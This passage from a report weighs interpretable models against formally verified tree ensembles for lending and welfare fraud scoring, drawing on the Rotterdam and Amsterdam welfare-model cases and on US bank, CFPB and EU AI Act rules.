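CORELS showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from eight other methods, including random forests and an early form of boosting. But seven of the eight ran on default settings, and their inputs were yes-or-no features made from broad bands. If "more than three prior offences" was the highest band, as the published lists suggest, the inputs to a random forest did not distinguish four offences from fourteen. The test therefore shows that short rules can match complex models on simplified data, but not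 that they can match the best model that could be built from the full records.

All the methods were also wrong about a third of the time, presumably because such records contain little information about who will face a new charge. Rudin's argument is strongest in these conditions, because a complex model has few additional patterns to find.

The methods differed more on a second problem. Angelino and colleagues used 29,595 records of people whom New York police had frisked or searched, about 5% of whom had a weapon. Logistic regression, support vector machines and boosting found the largest shares of the weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS found an intermediate share with relatively few false alarms. The better result depends on how many needless searches a city will accept to find one more weapon.

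The recidivism lists were unfair even though people could read their rules. They never used race, but they wrongly predicted a new charge for Black people much more often than for white people, as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the Black people in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white people. They claim only that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see its rules.

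The test most relevant to a lender is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on the data. One that she helped build won a recognition prize. It was an additive model, like an explainable boosting machine, so a reader could inspect each part of the score separately. This is good evidence about lending, but it comes from one dataset and predates tabular foundation models.

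### Faults that accuracy tests miss

There are reasons besides accuracy to prefer a readable model. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model of pneumonia risk in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals gave pneumonia patients with asthma more intensive care and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients to send home might have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive.

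Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the pattern held for them too. But an additive model has a separate term for asthma, so a doctor can see that it lowers the predicted risk, recognize the mistake and correct it.

A verifier could find the same fault in an ensemble of 800 trees by checking the property "asthma never lowers the predicted risk", but only if somebody thought to check asthma. Readable models can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, which is the best reason to prefer readability to verifiability. A hospital could reduce this disadvantage by asking doctors whether they expect each column to raise or lower the risk and checking the model against all their answers. It would still miss faults involving unexpected combinations of columns, as might someone reading an additive model with no terms for those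 combinations.

### How people use a model they can see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether an interpretable model helps the people who use it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The team publicly registered its hypotheses before collecting data, so it could not choose them to fit the results.

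The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online and divided into five groups of about 250. One group worked without a model. The other four groups had a model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded price for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference between these four groups came from the presentation.

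After ten practice apartments, each participant saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high, an error one might expect a participant who understood the model to notice.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Guess the model's prediction | Participants with the clear two-feature model did best |
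| Follow the model on ordinary apartments | The clear two-feature model brought no significant improvement |
| Correct the model on unusual apartments | Participants with clear models did worse |

The second result matters because participants were less accurate than the model and would have done better by following it more closely. The third is more worrying for Rudin, who expects readable models to make mistakes easier to catch.

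The second experiment used lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, and produced much the same results. In the third, participants estimated each price before and after seeing the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculated the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and changes to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model influenced participants about equally. Participants with clear models also corrected mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had considered each apartment before seeing the coefficients.

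The fourth experiment tested whether the coefficients distracted people from the unusual apartments. Among participants who saw a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms, the disadvantage of a clear model almost disappeared. The team also reanalysed the first two experiments and found that participants with the clear eight-feature model did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The team attributes these results to information overload, although it had not planned the reanalysis.

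A lender could warn loan officers about unusual applications without making its model readable, because a simple program can flag applications that differ from past ones. Asking loan officers for their own view before they see the score may also help. If eight coefficients are enough to overload people, printing an ensemble's trees beside each application would not help them.

These experiments are a poor guide to how doctors or caseworkers behave. Participants in the first experiment earned a flat $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and their errors harmed no one. A caseworker may use the same model on hundreds of cases, learn where it fails and know things about a family that are not in the model's data. Experience could make the coefficients more useful, but caseworkers with heavy workloads might not look at them.

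The experiments also tested people making one decision after another, whereas a reviewer looking for a fault like the one in the pneumonia model examines the model itself. Readability could therefore improve the review of a model before it goes into use, even if it never helps the loan officer decide on individual loans. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note that a regulator, a manager and a data scientist may need different things from a model.

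### Two philosophical objections

London (2019) objects that doctors accept effective treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades, for example, before anyone knew how it relieved pain. On this view, a hospital should judge a model by whether it works, and insisting on a readable model could harm patients if that model is less accurate.

Doctors can trust a drug without knowing how it works because trials compare patients who receive it with similar patients who don't. Testing a model's accuracy on old records is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what happens when people act on the predictions. The pneumonia model could have passed the accuracy test and still failed a trial. London's argument is strong for hospitals, because they can run trials of care guided by a model. Trials are harder for lenders, because they can learn whether a refused applicant would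 have repaid only by lending the money anyway. An applicant may also have a right to know the reason for a decision, however accurate the model is.

Krishnan (2020) argues that interpretability is seldom the real goal. People who ask for it often want something else, such as fair treatment or fewer errors, which they may be able to get more directly. This objection helps the case for verifiable models. If a bank is worried that age decides some cases, a proof that it never does removes the worry, while a readable plot of the effect of age may not settle whether age can ever change a decision. But the direct approach works only when somebody can state the goal precisely, which is hard for one such as "the model should not endanger patients".

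### Provably correct explanations for ensembles

Rudin's argument does not support large tree ensembles, because she counts them among the complex models. If simple models are as accurate as she believes, a lender should replace its 800 trees with a scorecard. Even if they are less accurate, her objections to black boxes apply to the 800 trees as much as to a neural network.

Provably correct explanations for tree ensembles partly answer her complaint that explanations misstate the model. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) uses the verifier VoTE to compute them. Each explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of columns whose values are enough to determine the decision. It is *minimal* if removing any column would make it insufficient.

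The method begins with all the applicant's values fixed. It frees one column and uses VoTE to check whether the decision could now change. If it could, the method fixes the column again; otherwise the column stays free. The method repeats this for each column, so a table with twenty columns needs twenty checks.

The explanation can depend on the order in which the method frees the columns. In the theory section's example with two trees, the lender refuses a 40-year-old with an income of 20 and a debt of 20. If the method frees income first, the refusal stands, because age and debt are a sufficient reason for it. Freeing either age or debt as well could lead to approval, so the explanation is "age and debt". If the method starts with debt and then age, it can free both, because the lender refuses everyone with an income below 30, so the explanation is "income".

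Both explanations are correct but incomplete. An applicant who heard only about income might raise it to 50, apply again and receive another refusal because of age and debt.

Törnblom and colleagues tested the method on boosted ensembles for 21 datasets, explaining up to 200 predictions for each. The models used 50 trees with a maximum depth of 3 or 4. The method took 65 seconds to explain all the predictions, compared with 2.4 hours for an earlier tool. With trees twice as deep, it took 85 seconds and the earlier tool took 57 hours. These ensembles have far fewer than 800 trees, so the method may not be as fast on the largest credit models.

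They also tried to list every minimal explanation of each prediction and succeeded for about 85% of the predictions. A *minimum* explanation is the minimal one with the lowest total weight, where the user sets the weight of each column. In these tests every column had the same weight, so the minimum explanations were the shortest.

| Dataset | Columns the model uses | Average number of minimal explanations | Most for one prediction | Average number of minimum explanations |
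|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 11 | 1.5 | 7 | 1.0 |
| pendigits | 16 | 111 | 263 | 7.0 |
| twonorm | 20 | 2,531 | 17,682 | 21.7 |
| sonar | 50 | 89,408 | 132,654 | 34.5 |

When a decision has thousands of correct explanations, a lender could choose one that leaves out an embarrassing feature, such as age. If a correct explanation leaves out age, changing the applicant's age alone would not have changed this decision. But the lender in the example could tell the 40-year-old about income without mentioning that age would matter at a higher income.

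Setting the costs differently could favour explanations that applicants find useful, but the lender would have to know which ones each applicant finds useful. Rudin raises a similar problem with advice about how to get a loan approved. One person may find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and another to get a better-paid job, and the lender usually doesn't know which.

These explanations are a counterexample to Rudin's claim that an explanation must be wrong if it does not reproduce the whole model, but they do not resolve her other objections. A list of columns does not help a judge decide how much weight to give a fact outside the table. It also would not reveal that a model had learned to treat asthma as protective, because it shows which columns determine a decision but not the direction of each one's effect.

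Rudin describes another type of model that provides short reasons without a search. The model is a list of conditions, and the lender refuses anyone who meets at least one. One condition might be "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades" (a trade is a credit account). Even if the list had hundreds of conditions, each refused applicant would need to see only one that they met, which would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. A lender that mainly needs to give reasons should compare such a list with its tree ensemble on recent loans before investing in software to explain the ensemble.

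## Reports on deployed systems

Two Dutch cities have used tree-based models to decide whose welfare benefits to investigate. Rotterdam had a large tree ensemble that nobody could follow by reading. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine so that people could see how it worked. Both cities let outsiders analyse their models in detail, so their records help show whether proof or readability would have protected anyone.

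### Rotterdam's risk score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were breaking the rules, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the code, the training data and the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021. The city had refused to release the data, but it accidentally left real records in the source code of a file of charts.

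The fraud prediction model was a gradient-boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each with up to nine questions. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Some investigations were document checks, and others involved home visits where officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

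The model was also not very accurate. Rotterdam evaluated it and found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Random investigations found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to that rate, the model was right about 32% of the time, so about two in three people it selected had broken no rules.

### Changing one input at a time

Lighthouse Reports tested each input in two ways. It first compared the scores of actual groups, such as the men and women in the training data. It then made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored both. The second test checks for sensitivity, but only among the roughly 12,700 people in the data.

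| Comparison | Groups as they were | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' share of the high-risk group, relative to their share of everyone | 1.7 | 1.09 (with one child) |
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |
| Chance of a high-risk score without the Dutch language requirement, relative to those who had met it | almost 2 | more than 1.5 |

The property "changing someone's gender never changes whether the city selects them" can be written in one line, and Rotterdam's model violated it. When the data listed everyone as women, the model gave high-risk scores to 1.25 times as many people as when it listed the same people as men. A sensitivity check would have exposed this before the city used the model, but so would a simple test like the journalists'. A verifier becomes useful when testing finds no violation. Rotterdam had written a script to check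 whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores but never ran it.

Today's tools could probably have produced a proof for Rotterdam's model, although SViM did not exist while the city was using it. If nine questions mean ten leaves, the whole ensemble had at most 5,000 leaves, a fifth of the maximum for the largest German credit model that SViM checked. Rotterdam's model had many more columns than the credit model, but SViM also handled image models with more than twice as many as Rotterdam's. The verifier would have needed a fixed cut-off, whereas Rotterdam's depended on the other people in the ranking. The city could have avoided this problem by limiting the effect on the score itself, for example by requiring that gender never change the score by more than 0.001.

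Deleting the gender column would have given the same guarantee without a verifier, but men and women would still have had different average scores. Women scored 0.01 higher on average, and gender alone added almost 0.02, so the other inputs must have lowered women's scores relative to men's by almost 0.01. Without gender's direct effect, and with everything else unchanged, men would have scored slightly higher. A similar guarantee would have helped parents little, because most of their over-representation came through related inputs, such as the length of their relationships.

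Checking one column at a time would have underestimated the effect of language. About 20 columns recorded some aspect of it, and together they made people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as likely to get a high-risk score as people with good Dutch. The property therefore has to name all of these columns. It also has to account for the links between columns. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 rules such as "a person who is not a parent has no children", mostly by reading the city's code. Without these rules, a verifier would return people who cannot exist, like the woman listed as a husband in the census example.

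### Faults in the data and the choice of inputs

Age had by far the largest influence on the score. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. A sensitivity check would have shown that age mattered but not that the model had so few examples of young people, which counting the rows would have revealed.

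It is also unclear whether the city should have forbidden the use of age. The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit asked a committee to judge each input, and *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) contains its advice. The committee accepted age and missed appointments but rejected gender, neighbourhood, low literacy, number of children, assertiveness and professional appearance. It also judged that complex training methods such as Rotterdam's could not meet its requirement that the city be able to explain how it selects people. A proof that the model ignored every rejected input would not have satisfied that requirement.

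Much of this was visible without analysing the trees. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have found the biases before using the model by examining its input categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's court of audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and produce biased results. Both sources support reviewing the list of inputs, which is possible for any model, including a neural network.

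The outcomes in the training data may have been biased too. They came from random checks, anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more fraud than other methods and more of them concern women, the model learns to associate women with fraud even if men break the rules just as often. Proofs about the finished model don't test whether such associations are accurate.

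Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations, so nobody outside the city knows how the model's errors were distributed. Lighthouse Reports could show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not whether it was wrong about them more often.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), these included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them,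 such as postal codes.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the totals for each group. These are its figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
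| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, but the last shows the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Amsterdam defined fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model wrongly selected non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

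The team tried to correct this by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and outcome in the weighted data, so features that stood in for nationality became less useful to the model. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents, a group the city had not checked for bias. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

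In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

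A verifier would have made no difference to the main problem, which was that the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others. In every version of Smart Check, changing only the applicant's nationality or gender never changed the result, because neither was an input. Anyone could have correctly certified this before the pilot, and the disparity would have remained.

Although the model was readable, Amsterdam's staff found the bias only by counting errors in each group. A plot can show how much a fourth address adds to the risk score, but not which groups tend to have four addresses or whether caseworkers had judged those people correctly in the past. Doctors could see the pneumonia model's fault because they knew that asthma should not lower a patient's risk, but Amsterdam's staff had no comparable knowledge about addresses.

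### The gap between a proved property and a fair outcome

Amsterdam's chosen goal was precise enough to write as a formula. For a group $g$, the share of people whom the model wrongly flags is

$$\sum_{x\ \text{flagged}} P(x\mid g)\;P(\text{no investigation needed}\mid x,g),$$

where $x$ runs over all possible applications. The model determines only which applications are in the sum. The two probabilities describe who applies and which of them have made no serious mistake, and a verifier cannot derive either from the trees.

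Suppose a model flags everyone with more than three addresses. In spring, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. The model flags 100 women and 160 men. Half of those flagged in each group needed no investigation, so the model has wrongly flagged 5% of the women and 8% of the men. By autumn, a housing shortage has forced more women to move. The model flags 200 of the next 1,000 women, half of them wrongly, and the men's figures stay the same. Women are now wrongly flagged more often than men, 10% against 8%, although nobody has changed the model.

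No proof can guarantee that two groups receive equal shares of wrongful flags in every population, unless the model never flags anyone. If a model flags any application, there could be a population in which everyone in one group submits that application without having made a mistake and everyone in the other group has done something wrong, so the first group receives all the wrongful flags. A city could prove a weaker statement that holds as long as certain rates stay within stated limits, but it would then have to monitor those rates.

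Different definitions of fairness can also conflict. The table's figures imply that the city's staff judged 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to deserve investigation. Suppose a new model flagged half of the deserving cases and 30% of the others in both groups. It would treat equally deserving cases alike, but it would wrongly flag 15.9% of all Dutch applicants and 12% of all non-Dutch ones, which fails Amsterdam's definition. A perfectly accurate model would avoid this conflict because it would wrongly flag no one, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The conflict arises when a model makes mistakes, as Smart Check often did.

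It is hard to say why the bias in Amsterdam changed direction. The applicants may have differed from those in the test, and the city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged roughly 132 women and 108 men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

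Small samples are a bigger problem for combinations of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that balancing the errors by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off. Four characteristics with two values each give 16 groups, or about 100 applicants per group in a pilot of this size. If the measured error rate in one group is 15%, the true rate could easily be 8% or 22%. A sensitivity proof avoids this problem because it holds for every individual and therefore for every combination. It could show that a model never treats two people differently because one is a migrant woman, but it could not show that migrant women suffer no more errors than others.

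### Checks that prevented harm

Smart Check's first test is a good example of a check that worked. It revealed a strong bias against people with a non-Western nationality before the model had affected any applicants, and the city did not use that version. The evidence is fairly strong because Lighthouse Reports reached the same result using figures for each group. But the journalists had to trust those figures, which the city produced on its own computers, and the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases.

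That check was a statistical test on past applications with known outcomes. It would have worked equally well on Rotterdam's 500 trees or on a neural network, so its success is a reason to test any model before using it. Rotterdam's internal tests also found bias that the city could not remove. The city changed the model's inputs four times, then suspended it in 2021, after it had been selecting people for about four years.

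Reviewing the inputs has prevented some uses of sensitive data. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and reduce the number of features, according to the Pulitzer Center. Van Schie and colleagues report that the Dutch police removed the share of residents with a non-Western migration background from a crime prediction system before using it nationwide in 2017. They add that the system still learned from past reports, which human bias had influenced. The evidence that removing this feature prevented harm is therefore weak.

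The Participation Council wanted Amsterdam to abandon the Smart Check experiment. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. That objection would apply to any model. But abandoning Smart Check did not make the process fair, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

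### The cases nobody reports

Failures like these are more likely to become public than successes. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam released its model, code and data. Lighthouse acknowledges in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that earlier reporting, including its own, covered the worst uses of such systems. Van Schie and colleagues list eight Dutch government systems, all chosen because they were discriminatory. If a bank's verifier finds a fault and the bank retrains the model before any customer applies, reporters have no victim to interview and the bank has little reason to announce the fault. Nobody can therefore estimate from these reports how often verification prevents harm.

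Neither city ran a neural network on the same cases, so the reports also cannot show whether one would have done better or worse than the trees. The published accounts describe statistical tests in both cities but no formal proofs. They show that a tree model can satisfy a sensible property and still distribute its errors unfairly, as Smart Check did, but not how a city would have fared if it had both proved the right properties and tested the outcomes.

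## What regulators ask for

The fourth premise of the case for trees is that regulators require or reward proof or readability. A lender needs to know whether each legal text is binding, whether it favours a class of model, whether it calls for explanation or proof, and whether a verified property would help the lender comply.

### American bank supervision

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on how banks should control the risk of relying on models. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated the guidance as if it had the force of law. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

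Banks face no supervisory criticism for not complying with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), so an examiner can't fault a bank merely for skipping a recommended check. In a footnote, regulators keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The agencies express no preference for trees or networks. They ask banks to weigh a model's *inherent risk* and its *materiality*. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. Materiality depends on what the bank uses the model for and how much business it affects. More risk calls for more thorough checks. A bank can therefore justify spending less on checking a five-line scorecard, but an ensemble of 800 trees has little advantage over a small network, since both are complex by any ordinary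 standard.

Under SR 26-2, a bank validates a model by assessing whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it while it is in use. The agencies accept that studying a model's theoretical construction may be impractical for some models, and suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. They don't mention formal verification.

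A bank could still offer a proof as evidence of sound design. If a verifier proves that a higher income never lowers the score, the validation team doesn't have to rely on a sample of applicants to check that claim. The 2011 guidance came closer to recommending such a proof, because it included sensitivity analysis, which checks that small changes to the inputs move the output no more than expected. SR 26-2 doesn't name such a test, but it does call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. A counterexample from a verifier would give those experts a specific case to show the developers.

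No proof about the model could replace the second part of validation. Whether borrowers repay as predicted also depends on the borrowers, so the bank has to wait and count the defaults.

### The position of tabular foundation models

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other kinds of AI. It does not define generative AI or mention tabular foundation models, so readers must infer whether it covers them.

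The guidance defines a model by what it does, which is to apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A foundation model that reads a table of past loans and returns a default risk of 30% fits this definition, so the guidance probably covers it when a bank uses it to score applicants. The argument for excluding it is that it is a pretrained transformer, like a language model, but it neither writes text nor takes actions. The guidance might not cover a similar model that a bank used to invent artificial customers.

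Two parts of the guidance would then be awkward for the bank. It would have to understand the design and development data of a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor kept some details secret. The development data for TabPFN-3 are artificial tables, so the bank would need some reason to think they resemble its loans. The guidance also ties the frequency of validation to how often a model changes. A foundation model's predictions can change whenever the bank updates the table of past customers, even without any retraining.

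The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Small banks, which have the most to gain from a foundation model, can generally follow their own procedures unless they rely heavily on complex models.

The rules may change again soon. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

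### Reasons for refusing a loan

The duty to give reasons has more force. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, binds American lenders of every size. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and rejected applicants are entitled to the specific reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives for an adverse decision to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one the applicant would find puzzling, such as "age of automobile". But it need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The bureau thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

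The bureau accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant scores 55:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 22 | 12 |
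| Debt | 25 | 26 | 1 |

The main reason is length of employment, followed by income. Anyone with the scorecard can check this in a minute.

The method assumes that each factor has points of its own. In an ensemble, one tree can use several columns together, and then the lender needs some rule for dividing the blame. The theory section's two trees refuse a 40-year-old with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, for a total of −0.5. They approve a 24-year-old with the same income and a debt of 5, for a total of +0.5. To explain the difference, the lender can start with the younger person and change one column at a time:

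| Order of changes | Effect of age | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then debt | +1 | −2 |
| Debt first, then age | −1 | 0 |

In the first order, the reason for the refusal is debt, and the applicant's age counted in his favour. In the second, the reason is age, and debt made no difference. Shapley values average the two orders, which gives 0 for age and −1 for debt. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the trees makes it the only correct one. The bureau also accepts other methods whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples, but it does not define what counts as similar when a model's factors have no separate scores. Neural networks have the same problem, so it is a reason to prefer scorecards and other additive models over both tree ensembles and neural networks.

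VoTE's provably correct explanations would not solve this, because a lender that disclosed only one of several sufficient reasons might omit a factor that the bureau would consider a principal reason.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to be more explicit about complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The bureau's archived *Innovation spotlight* cites that circular and states that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was one of the principal reasons.

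On 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The bureau also announced that it would cut its enforcement to what statutes require, citing the overlapping powers of other federal agencies and the states.

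The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. A lender that cannot identify the real reasons for a refusal still cannot give an accurate notice, whether its model is a neural network or 800 trees. But the warning is now weaker, and the bureau is less likely to act on it at the federal level.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. The numbers and content are similar enough that Liput may have confused the two. A lender should not rely on the new number without seeing the circular itself.

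### Lending rules that resemble properties

One rule in Regulation B could go into a verifier almost as it stands. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but it must treat applicants aged 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones. If $s(x,a)$ is the score of an applicant with age $a$ and other details $x$, and higher scores are better, a strict version of the rule is

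$$s(x,a)\ge s(x,b)\qquad\text{for every } x,\ a\ge 62 \text{ and } b<62.$$

The two trees break it. With an income of 40 and a debt of 15, they approve a 24-year-old and refuse a 62-year-old.

The formula may be stricter than the law. The bureau wrote its interpretation with scorecards in mind, where each age category gets a fixed number of points, and it refers to elderly applicants "as a class" when discussing lenders with several scorecards. A court might accept an ensemble that favoured older applicants in general but penalized a few with unusual combinations of details. A lender that could prove its ensemble satisfies the formula would not need to argue this point.

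Verification software could search an ensemble for violations of the rule, but the lender has simpler ways to comply. It can leave age out of the model, or train the trees with a monotonicity constraint so that the score never falls as age rises. However, the constraint would also stop the model from rating a 40-year-old below an otherwise identical 30-year-old.

A third way works for any model, including a foundation model that nobody can verify. When an applicant is 62 or older, the lender computes 45 scores, one at the applicant's real age and one at each age from 18 to 61, and uses the highest. If the lender records ages in whole years and accepts only adults, the strict rule holds for everyone. The lender may approve a few more risky loans to older people, but Regulation B expressly allows lenders to favour them.

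Another rule forbids lenders from discounting income because it comes from part-time work or a pension. A model with separate columns for full-time and part-time earnings could learn from past loans to give part-time earnings less weight, but the bureau requires lenders to judge such income individually, not from aggregate statistics. The property to prove is that moving $1,000 from the full-time column to the part-time one never lowers the score. Lenders can again avoid the need for a proof by scoring the applicant's total income as a single figure, which the bureau allows.

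Lenders are not allowed to consider race or sex, but other inputs can stand in for them. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as such proxies.

Regulation B, a federal lending regulation, used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral criterion could count as discrimination if it led to worse results for a protected group. An April 2026 rule removed this test, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The regulation now prohibits neutral criteria only when they function as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. A verifier can establish how a score depends on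 a rent record, but not why the lender chose to use one.

National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* reports that in July the CFPB deleted references to effects on groups from its examination procedures but kept a module on the risks of lenders' models.

Some states are moving the other way. The August edition of Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that Illinois has enacted an effects-based standard for credit decisions. The National Fair Housing Alliance is also challenging the new federal rule in court. By September, according to Ballard Spahr, mortgage bankers were suing New Jersey over a similar rule, and state bank supervisors had published a framework for examining AI. Colorado has also adopted AI rules, and their definition of financial services includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's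 *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

A nationwide lender therefore still needs to compare outcomes between groups. Those outcomes depend on who applies, as they did in Amsterdam, so a proof about the model cannot establish them.

### Credit and benefits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are also high-risk. Companies that breach the Act's duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

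Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The user here is the bank or public authority, not the applicant. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to help explain an output. The words "where applicable" would make little sense if every lawful system had to be interpretable, so Article 13 does not seem to require interpretable models, although it could be read that way.

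Article 15 comes closest to requiring verification. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience to errors and, where appropriate, protection against inputs designed to fool the model. Proofs of local robustness are natural evidence for this, although a lender could prove only that a certain share of its decisions would stay the same under small changes to the input. Article 15 does not specify what share is enough, and it does not require proof.

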